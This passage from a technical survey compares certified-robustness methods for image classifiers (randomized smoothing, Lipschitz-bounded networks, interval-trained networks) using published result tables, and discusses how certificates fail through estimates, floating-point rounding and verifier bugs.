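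But denoising 100,000 copies of each image takes a long time. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) trained one network to classify a noisy copy in a single pass, without first producing a clean image. In the first stage of training, the network learns to give similar internal representations to copies of the same image at neighbouring noise levels, and different ones to copies of other images. In the second stage, it learns the class labels from noisy images, separately for each σ.

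The next table gives the ImageNet results that Lei and colleagues list, again for 500 photographs. Times are per certified image. The denoiser and the faster run of the smaller representation model used 10,000 noisy copies, and the others used 100,000.

| Base classifier | Time | Clean | At 0.5 | At 1 | At 1.5 | At 2 | At 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on noisy images | 1 min 20 s | 67.0% | 49.0% | 37.0% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 15.0% |
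| Adversarial training | 1 min 20 s | 67.0% | 56.0% | 43.0% | 37.0% | 27.0% | 25.0% |
| Diffusion denoiser | 3 min 52 s | 76.2% | 61.0% | 41.4% | 28.0% | 21.2% | 17.2% |
| Representation model, smaller | 6 s | 76.6% | 62.6% | 45.2% | 33.8% | 27.0% | 22.0% |
| Representation model, deeper | 1 min 41 s | 77.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% | 25.0% |

The first row combines the best entries from all three noise levels in the 2019 table, so no single network has both the 67% clean accuracy and the 19% certified accuracy at radius 2. The other rows also appear to combine results from different networks.

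Adversarial training helped most at large radii, where it raised certified accuracy by 8 to 10 points. The denoiser helped most at small radii and was slightly worse than ordinary noise training at a radius of 1.5. The deeper representation model did at least as well as the other methods in the table at every radius, though it matched adversarial training at 2.5.

The row for the denoiser comes from a re-run with a smaller classifier and probably understates the method. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) lists certified accuracy of 54.3% at radius 1 and 29.5% at radius 2 for the denoiser from Carlini's group. By these figures, the denoiser is three points (15 images in a test of 500) ahead of the deeper representation model at radius 1 and three points behind at radius 2.

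The figures for DensePure, a variant that denoises in several steps, disagree even more. Emmanouilidis and colleagues list 67.0% at radius 1, while the re-run gave 38.4% and took 52 minutes per image. (The paper by Emmanouilidis and colleagues also proposes a fast classifier of its own, but that classifier's radii rely on CLEVER estimates and are therefore not proofs.)

### Choosing the noise for each image

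The noise level σ that gives the largest radius varies from image to image, but a user can't simply choose the best σ for each one, because the theorem assumes that the altered input receives the same noise as the original. If σ depends on the input, a small change to the image could switch σ to a level at which the vote has a different result.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, solve this by certifying the choice of σ as well. They prove that σ may vary with the input as long as it is constant within the certified ball. A second smoothed classifier selects σ for each image from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and its certificate gives a radius R_σ within which the selection stays the same. The main classifier, smoothed with the selected σ, has its own certified radius R_c. The final certified radius is the smaller of R_σ and R_c, and its error probability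 is at most the sum of the error probabilities of the two certificates.

Sun and colleagues compute the certified radius of each training image at every noise level and use these radii as soft targets to train the additional classifier. Training therefore penalizes the choice of a noise level that loses most of the radius more heavily than one that is nearly as good as the best. On CIFAR-10, certifying an image from 10,000 copies took 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 seconds for ordinary smoothing.

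The ImageNet results below all use a diffusion denoiser and the same large classifier design. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier for the variable-noise version.

| Noise | Clean | At 0.5 | At 1 | At 1.5 | At 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 for every image | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| σ = 1 for every image | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Chosen for each image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

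At every radius in the table, one of the two fixed noise levels does better than the variable one, so the best fixed σ for a given radius is the better choice for a user who cares only about that radius. But with variable noise, a single system keeps almost all of the clean accuracy and still certifies 17% of images at radius 2, where σ = 0.5 certifies none. The gains of 9% to 17% that Sun and colleagues report for radii from 0.5 to 1.5 are relative improvements over an earlier method with variable noise.

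On CIFAR-10, the variable version beat every fixed noise level at radius 2, certifying 6.7% compared with at most 4.9%. But at radius 0.5, it certified 45.3%, well below the 57.0% for a fixed σ of 0.25.

### Why the ℓ∞ radius shrinks with dimension

Gaussian noise gives ℓ2 certificates, which become much weaker for large images when converted to the ℓ∞ norm. Changing all d input values by c gives an ℓ2 norm of c√d, so an ℓ2 radius of r guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only r/√d. A typical ImageNet input has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, so √d is 388. An ℓ2 radius of 1 then covers changes of about 0.66/255 per value. Covering 8/255, a common target on CIFAR-10, would require an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. Since the certified radius is capped at 3.8σ, σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the noise level that reduced clean accuracy to 44% in 2019.

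Larger images tolerate more noise. If we double the width and height of an image and average each block of four pixels, the noise in the average is half as strong as in the single pixels. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that a smoothed classifier for the small image can be turned into one for the large image with twice the noise level σ and twice the ℓ2 radius. But √d also doubles, so the ℓ∞ radius, which is the ℓ2 radius divided by √d, stays the same.

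In practice, ℓ2 radii have not grown in proportion to √d, where d is the input dimension. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) observe in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* that these radii are similar on small and large images, so the ℓ∞ radius shrinks as images grow. They cite 2020 proofs by Kumar and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Blum and colleagues that this limitation is intrinsic to the existing smoothing certificates. Other noise distributions had brought only limited improvements.

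Their own method is meant to get past the barrier by measuring, in addition to the class probability, how often the base classifier is right when the noise is drawn only from vectors below a certain length. The linear classifier in the proof by Cohen and colleagues makes some of its errors on these shorter vectors. If the base classifier makes none there, that worst case is impossible and a larger radius may be provable.

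Under this condition, and with a modified Gaussian noise, the 2022 paper proves an ℓ2 radius of at least 0.02σ√d for sufficiently large d. The corresponding ℓ∞ radius is 0.02σ, which would be about 5/255 with σ = 1, and it no longer shrinks as the image grows. The theorem assumes that the base classifier makes no errors on the shorter vectors, which no finite sample can establish. In experiments with the usual 100,000 copies, the method certified larger radii than the standard procedure on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

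## Choosing a method: the figures side by side

Published results for different certification methods rarely use the same norm and radius. Interval-trained networks come with ℓ∞ certificates, while Lipschitz-bounded networks and smoothing mostly give ℓ2 certificates. A user has to convert the radii before comparing the results.

### Converting between norms

For an input with d values, an ℓ2 certificate with radius r covers ℓ∞ changes only up to r/√d, because changing every value by more than that moves the input outside the ℓ2 ball. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d is 3,072 and r/√d is about r/55.

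| ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ radius covered, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ radius covered, ImageNet at 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 0.65/255 | 0.09/255 |
| 108/255 | 1.95/255 | 0.28/255 |
| 0.5 | 2.30/255 | 0.33/255 |
| 1 | 4.60/255 | 0.66/255 |
| 2 | 9.20/255 | 1.31/255 |

Converting from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 is just as wasteful. A perturbation that changes only one input value has equal ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms, so an ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 8/255. That is less than a quarter of the smallest radius in the usual ℓ2 comparisons.

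Results at different radii can sometimes be compared. Certified accuracy never increases as the radius grows, so a classifier that certifies 57% of images at radius 0.5 certifies at least 57% at 0.42.

### The best results for each family

The table lists the strongest recent figures for each family. The ℓ2 Lipschitz rows come from Hu and colleagues, and the smoothing rows come from Sun and colleagues, who re-ran the diffusion denoiser from Carlini's group. The ℓ∞ rows come from Melis and colleagues. Each smoothing certificate has an error probability of at most 0.001, and the other certificates are deterministic.

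| Dataset and radius | Method | Clean | Certified | Cost per certificate | Extra data | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | AD-CERT | 98.9% | 94.0% | 5 s | none | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% | 26 s | none | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.7% | 35.8% | 4 s | none | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8% | 40.4% | one pass | none listed | 10,000 |
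| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 108/255 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 55.8% | one pass | generated images | not stated |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | Smoothing, σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 14 s | pretrained networks | 10,000 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 36/255 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% | one pass | none | not stated |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 1 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% | one pass | none | not stated |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 1 | Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 52.4% | 10,000 noisy copies | pretrained networks | about 500 |

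The table leaves out DensePure because its published figures at radius 1 on ImageNet differ by almost 30 points. The test-set sizes for smoothing are inferred from the precision of the results. The CIFAR-10 figures move in steps of 0.01 points, which requires 10,000 images, while every ImageNet figure is a multiple of 0.2, which is consistent with a test of 500 images. With 500 images, a result near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 points.

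The times for AD-CERT are averages: the total certification time divided by the number of images. Individual times vary widely, since the verifier finishes many images almost instantly but spends up to 1,000 seconds on others. At 2/255, a deterministic certificate from AD-CERT takes longer on average than a smoothing certificate from 10,000 copies, although the two experiments used different processors.

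Lipschitz certificates are far quicker. Lai and colleagues timed a small ten-layer network with BRONet's orthogonal layers at 0.9 seconds for the CIFAR-100 test set, or about 0.1 milliseconds per image. (The caption mentions both seconds and minutes; if the unit is minutes, the figure is about 5 milliseconds per image.) The same network took 5.3 seconds with SOC layers, which apply several convolutions in place of one.

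### Smoothing and Lipschitz networks at the same ℓ2 radius

On CIFAR-10, the two families are close at a radius of 108/255, or about 0.42. Smoothing certifies 57.0% at the larger radius of 0.5, so it certifies at least that much at 0.42. LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at 0.42 and has higher clean accuracy, but it needs generated training images to reach that certified figure. Without generated images, the best Lipschitz figure at this radius is AOL's 49.0%, with a clean accuracy of only 71.6%.

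At smaller radii, LipNeXt does better than smoothing with a variable noise level. It certifies 68.6% at a radius of 72/255 (about 0.28), while the best variable-noise system that Sun and colleagues list certifies 63.5% at 0.25. The two approaches are hard to compare at larger radii because papers on Lipschitz networks seldom report CIFAR-10 results beyond 108/255. Smoothing still certifies 28.6% at radius 1.

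Smoothing certifies far more ImageNet images than LipNeXt. At radius 1, it certifies 52.4% and LipNeXt 22.4%, a gap much too large to be due to chance in a 500-image test. Smoothing also leads at radius 36/255. It certifies 64.4% at radius 0.5, so it certifies at least that share at 36/255, where the best LipNeXt model certifies 41.2%.

These comparisons involve whole systems, so they do not show which certificate is tighter. The ImageNet smoothing system combines a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million, both pretrained by others, while Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt from scratch on ImageNet alone. For networks that assign a class to every pixel, *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) offers a cleaner test because it applied both certificates to the same Lipschitz-bounded network. Smoothing needed more than 1,000 noisy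 copies to certify more than the Lipschitz bound did, and at equal robustness the Lipschitz certificate was over 2,000 times as fast. With an unconstrained base network, smoothing was already ahead with 120 passes at a radius of 0.17. Much of smoothing's advantage therefore seems to come from being free to use a better base network.

### Whether an ℓ2 certificate can serve for ℓ∞ changes

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) says earlier work achieved state-of-the-art ℓ∞ robustness by converting smoothing certificates. This is plausible for small changes to small images. Covering ℓ∞ changes of up to 2/255 on CIFAR-10 requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.43, so the smoothing system in the table certifies at least 57.0% of images against such changes. AD-CERT certifies 65.1%, but its clean accuracy is seven points lower than the smoothing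 system's. That system was built from existing networks, and a smoothed classifier trained for this radius could do better.

The conversion is not competitive at 8/255, where it requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. The best smoothing result that Sun and colleagues list at 1.75 is 8.8%, compared with 35.8% for AD-CERT and 40.4% for SortNet.

The weakness at 8/255 comes partly from loose conversion, but BRONet itself is also less robust to ℓ∞ changes than a network trained for them. Lai and colleagues trained BRONet for ℓ2 certificates and then attacked it with ℓ∞ changes. It kept 68.8% accuracy at 2/255 but only 21.0% at 8/255, so no certificate could raise its certified accuracy at 8/255 above 21.0%.

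### The example network

The methods also give very different radii for the network g(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5) at x = 1, where the true safe radius is 1. The last column gives the radius for the best rewriting of g found in the earlier sections.

| Method | Radius for g as written | Radius after rewriting g |
|---|---|---|
| Global Lipschitz constant (product of norms) | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Interval bounds | 0.25 | 1 |
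| Local Lipschitz constant | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Triangle relaxation | 1 | 1 |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.5, 100,000 copies | about 0.99 | about 0.99 |

(The entries of 1 mean that the method certifies every radius below 1.)

These figures don't rank the methods in general. Interval bounds tie for last on g as written but tie for first after g is rewritten, and interval training works by finding weights like those in the rewritten version. The network has only two hidden units, so a relaxation can accumulate almost no error, whereas accumulated error is the main difficulty on deep networks. The network also has only one input value, so the factor √d equals 1.

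Smoothing benefits from the example's single decision boundary and from a convenient noise level. With σ = 0.25, the ceiling of 3.8σ would have limited the radius to 0.95 for the same network and input. Smoothing's certificate also applies to the vote, while the other four certificates apply to g itself.

### The argument over deterministic certificates

Hu and colleagues object that smoothing's certificates can be wrong, and they consider even an error rate below 0.1% unacceptable for security-critical uses. They also object that smoothing needs thousands or tens of thousands of passes per image, which has confined most evaluations to 1,000 images or fewer. They add that lowering the error rate would require many more noisy copies of each image.

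A user of smoothing can make errors extremely rare with little loss of radius. Sun and colleagues calculate radii for 100,000 copies with σ = 1 when 99% of the copies fall in the winning class. The radius is 2.290 at an error probability of 0.001 and 2.285 at 0.0002. The same calculation for a probability of one in a billion gives about 2.26, still from 100,000 copies. The loss is greater when the vote is unanimous, where the maximum radius drops from 3.8σ to about 3.5σ. The error probability never reaches zero, however, so smoothing does not qualify if a regulation or contract requires a proof without any probability of error.

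The objection about computation is stronger. At the 110 seconds per image that Cohen and colleagues needed in 2019, certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take about two months on one processor. Newer base classifiers take much less time but still need thousands of passes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification almost ten times as fast, by passing the noise through a local linear approximation of the network. It also reports 76.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 3, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its table. However, these radii are proven only if the analysis also limits the approximation error, because a linear approximation is not itself a bound.

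Sun and colleagues argue for smoothing on the grounds that deterministic methods give exact guarantees but scale poorly to large models. LipNeXt has weakened this claim, since Hu and colleagues trained a version with two billion parameters and saw steady gains from size. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, widening the network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Extra depth stopped helping, with accuracy at 26.9% for 64 layers and 26.8% for 128. On the full dataset, going from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points, so at that rate size alone will not close a gap of 30 points.

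The two sides of the dispute are closer than they seem. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks that are certifiable by design, counts smoothing as another way of imposing a Lipschitz constant, though one that produces a classifier users can evaluate only by sampling.

### A small network and ℓ∞ changes

For a small network that must withstand ℓ∞ changes, the best-supported choice is to train with both attacks and interval bounds, as AD-CERT and MTL-IBP do, and then certify with α,β-CROWN. The training matters more than the verifier. Melis and colleagues tried to certify their adversarially trained teachers, which have the same design as the final AD-CERT networks. The teacher for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 kept 72.4% accuracy under attack, four points more than the AD-CERT network, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

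At a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, SortNet has better clean and certified accuracy and is quicker to certify. It loses this advantage at 2/255, so a user whose radius lies between these two should test both designs.

### A large image model when sampling is affordable

For large photographs and ℓ2 changes, smoothing with a pretrained denoiser and classifier gives by far the highest certified accuracy. The main decision is the noise level σ, which should be based on the largest radius that matters. With 10,000 noisy copies and an error probability of 0.001, the largest certifiable radius is about 3.2σ, so σ = 0.5 works for radii up to about 1.6. This matches the ImageNet results, where certified accuracy falls from 34.8% at radius 1.5 to zero at 2.

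Choosing a noise level for each image makes sense only if one system has to serve a wide range of radii. Sun and colleagues spent about 5,400 GPU-hours on ImageNet just to find the best level for each training image. The list of levels should be short. On CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.25 and 0.5 to choose from, the system certified 25.9% of images at radius 1. Adding σ = 1 reduced this to 19.9% but allowed certificates at radii the shorter list could not reach.

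None of these methods helps much against ℓ∞ changes to full-size photographs. On ImageNet, an ℓ2 radius of 2 covers only ℓ∞ changes of up to 1.31/255 per pixel value, and smoothing with σ = 1 certifies 24.0% of images at that radius.

### Quick certificates without any probability of error

A system that must certify every input as it arrives, with no chance of sampling error, needs a bound that can be computed in one or two passes. For ℓ2 changes, this means a Lipschitz-bounded network such as LipNeXt or BRONet. On small images, such a network loses little accuracy compared with smoothing if generated training data are available. The LipNeXt row for CIFAR-10 is within about a point of the smoothing row, though at a slightly smaller radius. On ImageNet at radius 1, choosing a Lipschitz-bounded network over smoothing cuts certified accuracy by more than half and clean accuracy from 74.4% to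 41.0%, so a smaller radius may be the only practical target.

The user has to choose the radius before training, because Hu and colleagues needed different LipNeXt models for radii of 36/255 and 1. For ℓ∞ changes, SortNet also certifies in a single pass. The alternative is an interval-trained ReLU network, but the user should put enough weight on the interval loss that interval bounds alone can certify the network, because branch and bound would take too long.

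## Checking a certificate before relying on it

Every comparison of methods relies on the published certificates being valid. Some are invalid because the calculation contains an estimate, a rounding error or a bug. Others are valid but prove less than a reader may think.

### An estimate in place of a bound

CLEVER, a 2018 score by Weng and co-authors, statistically estimates the local Lipschitz constant, for which Hein and Andriushchenko's Theorem 2.1 needs an upper bound. It computes the gradient of the predicted class's lead over another class at many random points in a ball around the input. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution, which describes maxima that have an upper limit, to the largest gradient norms and uses the estimated limit as the Lipschitz constant. This works on full-size ImageNet networks, but the estimate can be too low.

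Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed how large CLEVER's overestimate can be. He put a staircase function before a network to round each input value to one of, say, 255 levels. The combined function is flat almost everywhere, so every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER gives the same result as for a constant function, although the network is as fragile as before. CLEVER requires a Lipschitz constant, which a staircase lacks. Replacing the jumps with very steep ramps provides one, but the problem remains because samples almost never land on the narrow ramps.

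Suppose a one-input classifier has a score of 0.5 above x = 0.9 and −0.5 below it, with a ramp one millionth wide in between. If CLEVER samples 20,000 points between 0.5 and 1.5, the chance that any of them hits the ramp is about 2%. If none does, CLEVER gives a radius of 0.5 at x = 1 without any warning, although the decision changes at a distance of 0.1.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that CLEVER is a tool for designers who know how their network processes its input. These designers can leave out the staircase and compute gradients only for the network behind it. Weng and colleagues tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network. Reducing each colour channel to 3 bits lowered the average CLEVER score against the runner-up class from 0.142 to 0.102, so the flat steps did not make the network look more robust.

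This answers the objection for flat regions the user knows about, but the score is still an estimate. On a CIFAR network, the average score was 0.024, and an attack needed an average change of 0.101. A score below the attack's distance can still exceed the true safe radius.

A calculation that otherwise looks like a proof can also contain estimates. Power iteration, which Lipschitz-margin training uses to estimate norms, can underestimate a norm unless the user adds an error term. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, instead uses Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above.

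### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

The proofs behind most certificates assume exact arithmetic, but computers round after almost every operation. In float32, the usual 32-bit format, one rounding changes a number by at most about six parts in 100 million. These errors enter both when the certifier computes its bound and when the network computes its scores.

According to Murray, Jia and Rinard produced the first false certificates of this kind from exact verifiers in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020). They adjusted the brightness of test images to find inputs almost exactly at the chosen distance from the decision boundary, where a tiny error determines the outcome. Zombori and co-authors built networks that an exact verifier reports as robust even though a hidden trigger changes their decisions.

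Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, produced false certificates without altering the starting images or using specially built networks. They moved each test image towards the decision boundary in tiny steps until the decision changed, then tested whether a verifier would certify the original image at exactly that distance. On an ordinary MNIST network, a mixed-integer verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images, or 16%. A similar attack on randomized smoothing succeeded on up to 21% of MNIST images, although the stated error probability was 0.1%.

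These rates overstate the practical danger. The altered images lie at the edge of the certified radius, and Jin and colleagues measured their distance in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which also rounds. When they applied a stricter test to linear classifiers on MNIST, using a guaranteed upper limit on the distance, the highest success rate fell from 23% to 0.16%.

Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius does not reliably fix the problem, because the rounding error grows with the number of operations and the size of the values. Jin and colleagues report that it is easy to construct a linear classifier with adversarial examples even 0.1 inside the computed radius. Their fix replaces every number in the calculation with an interval, rounds its ends outwards, and returns the lower end of the radius interval. On random linear classifiers, this cut the attack success rate from about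 50% to zero. Voráček and Hein proposed a separate fix for smoothing.

Interval arithmetic in a certifier accounts for rounding errors in the certifier's calculation but not in the network's. Murray tested a certifier that computes in exact fractions and that Tobler and co-authors had formally verified. The networks still ran in float32, and Murray found false certificates for all three image classifiers tried, though only at radii of about 0.000002 or less. A search among ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates at the standard radii, such as an ℓ2 distance of 0.3 on MNIST.

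Someone who supplies the network can do more damage. Murray added 1,000,000 to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted the effect again at the output. In exact arithmetic the two changes nearly cancel. In float32, the large numbers cause rounding errors big enough to change the decision. Clean accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. A similar change to the CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of those issued.

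Murray's repair adds a term to the usual condition:

margin > L · ε + E.

Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the margin, ε is the radius, and E bounds the total effect of rounding on the margin at the original input and anywhere in the ball. A larger L cannot replace E, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. In float32, the repair lowered certified accuracy from 95.4% to 95.2% on MNIST and from 36.0% to 17.0% on CIFAR-10. Measuring the rounding errors against a more precise run of the network raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.5%. In float16, the method certified no inputs.

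Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt in bfloat16, a 16-bit format coarser than float16, and do not discuss rounding in its certificates. A certificate's validity depends only on the final weights and the arithmetic of the deployed network, so training in bfloat16 does not by itself invalidate it. However, the certificates assume that the final matrices are orthogonal, and small departures from this multiply across layers. LipNeXt has 96 such matrices, three in each of its 32 blocks. If each stretched its input by 0.1%, the Lipschitz constant could be 1.10 instead of 1, making the stated radius 10% too large. A user can check for stretching by computing an upper bound on the norm of each final matrix in high precision.

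Rounding error while the network runs is harder to bound in 16-bit formats. Many processors add up 16-bit products in float32, which reduces the error, but Murray leaves the analysis of such hardware to future work. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN and most other verifiers assume exact arithmetic for the network and their own calculations.

### Bugs in verifiers

Anyone can check a verifier's counterexample by running the network on it, but a wrong "verified" result can go unnoticed if no other program finds a counterexample. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) exposed such errors by planting counterexamples. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen points by a very small margin, and used adversarial training to make the networks robust elsewhere. They then discarded every planted point that strong attacks could find, which left 206 problems on which "verified"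 is certainly wrong.

α,β-CROWN and another verifier, NeuralSAT, each gave this wrong answer in one of their two modes for all ten planted problems on two networks with average pooling. Both compute bounds with the same library, whose code treated pooling windows as lying exactly side by side. Its developers have since fixed the error. A 2023 version of Marabou, a third verifier, gave 29 wrong answers on networks with tanh units or a transformer design, for reasons that remain unknown. No verifier failed on the fully connected ReLU networks or on the convolutional ReLU networks without pooling. Certificates for networks with less common layers therefore deserve more suspicion, and agreement between two verifiers is weak evidence of correctness if they share code.

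The annual competition for verifiers now uses this idea. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a set of problems that all have counterexamples, many of which are hard for attacks to find. In the 2026 competition, programs earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 problems and gave one incorrect result. NeuralSAT gave 94 incorrect results, and Agate, an early prototype, gave 955. Five of the thirteen programs gave no incorrect results.

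These counts include answers that lacked a required counterexample, so not every answer counted is a false proof. They also leave out any false proof that no other program refuted. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the stated limits, so "verified" and "violated" could both count as correct for the same problem. In 2026, a counterexample had to meet the specification exactly to refute a proof.

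The organisers eventually want to require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program could check. Formal proofs of the theory do not fully guarantee that a certificate is correct. Murray proved the rounding theory in Rocq, where a computer checks every step, but separate, unverified Python code issues the certificates.

### What the percentages count

The same test run can produce very different percentages. One of Murray's networks classifies particle-physics data with a clean accuracy of 71.9%. The real-arithmetic check certified 82.9% of the 500,000 test inputs. Its certified accuracy is only 62.7%, the share of inputs that were both certified and correctly classified. The other 20.2% were certified but misclassified. Of the correctly classified inputs alone, 87.2% were certified.

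Abstentions also belong in the denominator of certified accuracy. If a smoothed classifier abstains on 200 of 1,000 images and certifies 480 correct decisions, its certified accuracy is 48%, not 60%.

A verifier's time limit can change the ranking of two networks. Ladner and colleagues describe two CIFAR-10 networks trained with MTL-IBP for an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, a standard one with a certified accuracy of 66.0% and a wider one with 60.3%. But α,β-CROWN, limited to 1,000 seconds per image, ran out of time on 6.6% of the images for the standard network and 14.3% for the wider one. Their true robust accuracies could therefore be as high as 72.6% and 74.6%, so the wider network may be more robust.

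For smoothing, an error probability of 0.001 per input allows an average of up to ten wrong certificates among 10,000 inputs. This hardly affects certified accuracy, but it matters if a single wrong certificate could cause harm. To be 99.9% sure that all 10,000 certificates are right, a user would need an error probability of one in ten million per input.

The standard procedure also requires the user to fix the number of noisy copies in advance. As Voráček points out, a user who finds 100,000 copies inconclusive cannot simply draw more and test again, because the first test has used up the allowed error probability. Someone who ran the procedure 100 times on one image and kept the largest radius could raise the error probability to almost 10%.

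A small test set adds a separate uncertainty. The margin of error is 4.4 percentage points with 500 images and about 1 point with 10,000.

### Changes outside the ball

Pixel norms are a poor measure of many real changes. A sticker that covers 16 × 16 pixels can alter 768 colour values by up to 1 each, an ℓ2 change of almost 28, but smoothing certificates for ImageNet seldom reach a radius of 3. Rotation, fog and snow can change nearly every pixel.

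Certificates for such changes need their own proof. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who can alter everything inside one square patch of limited size. Their method builds on earlier work that places masks over parts of the image, at enough positions that at least one hides the whole patch wherever it is.

Suppose the network gives a clean image the same label under every pair of masks. If an attacker adds a patch, some mask hides it, and with that mask in place, every second mask still gives the original label. If the first mask misses the patch, the second masks cannot all give the same wrong label, because one of them hides the patch and restores the original label. The classifier can therefore look for a first mask under which every second mask gives the same label, and return that label.

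Earlier masking methods could not certify an image that already contained a harmful patch, the case that matters in practice. MRCert, which checks combinations of up to four masks, can certify some of these images. On ImageNet, with a patch size of 16 pixels, it reached 35.1% on its own measure of certified accuracy for patched images. The certificate holds only if the input is clean or contains a single patch of the allowed size. It does not cover small changes spread over the whole image.

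### A checklist

A user should be able to answer these questions about a published certificate:

- Which norm measures the change, and how did the developers scale the inputs?
- Does the radius cover the changes that the classifier will meet in use?
- How many test inputs did the developers use, and how did they select them?
- Does the denominator include every test input, with misclassifications, abstentions and timeouts counted as failures?
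- Which verifier and version gave the answers, and with what time limit?
- If the certificate is probabilistic, what is the error probability per input, and did the developers fix the sample size in advance?
- In which number format will the network run, and does the proof allow for rounding?
- Does an attack on the deployed version, within the certified radius, fail on every certified input? One success refutes a deterministic certificate, but failure is weak evidence, because strong attacks also missed the planted counterexamples.

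## Why certified accuracy stays below clean accuracy

Certified networks certify far fewer images than they classify correctly, and they classify fewer images correctly than ordinary networks do. Loose proofs are a likely cause, since every fast method overestimates how much a change to the input can affect the output. A network can also lose certified accuracy because it really is fragile, or because training for certification made it a worse classifier.

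### Splitting the gap into three losses

Experiments can measure three losses separately:

- The **training cost** is the clean accuracy that a network gives up, compared with a reference network, because its developers trained it for certification.
- The **vulnerable share** is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly until an attack changes them. No verifier could ever certify these images.
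- The **unproved share** is the share that resists the attack but that the verifier cannot certify. The attack may have missed some harmful changes, so this is the most that better verification could add.

Melis and colleagues compared each AD-CERT student network with its adversarially trained teacher, which has the same seven-layer design. They measured attacked accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The table uses the teacher as the reference network, and the last three columns are in percentage points.

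| Dataset and radius | Teacher: clean / attacked | Student: clean / attacked / certified | Training cost | Vulnerable share | Unproved share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55 / 41.99 | 53.69 / 36.69 / 35.84 | 19.86 | 17.00 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67 / 72.41 | 79.21 / 68.39 / 65.08 | 9.46 | 10.82 | 3.31 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78 / 33.16 | 40.06 / 31.14 / 28.19 | 6.72 | 8.92 | 2.95 |
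| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43 / 93.83 | 98.85 / 94.64 / 93.98 | 0.58 | 4.21 | 0.66 |

At 8/255, a perfect verifier could raise the student's certified accuracy by at most 0.85 points. SortNet certifies 40.4% at this radius, more than the student's accuracy under attack, so better verification alone could not raise the student to SortNet's level. At 2/255, the unproved share is larger but still the smallest of the three losses.

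The teacher resists the attack on 41.99% of images at 8/255, but the verifier did not certify it on any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each. If a verifier could certify every image on which the teacher resists the attack, users could deploy the teacher instead of the student and gain 19.86 points of clean accuracy and up to 6.15 points of certified accuracy. At 2/255, the gains would be 9.46 points and up to 7.33 points. Loose proofs therefore reduce accuracy much more by requiring developers to train networks that a verifier can certify than by missing robust images in the final check of a student.

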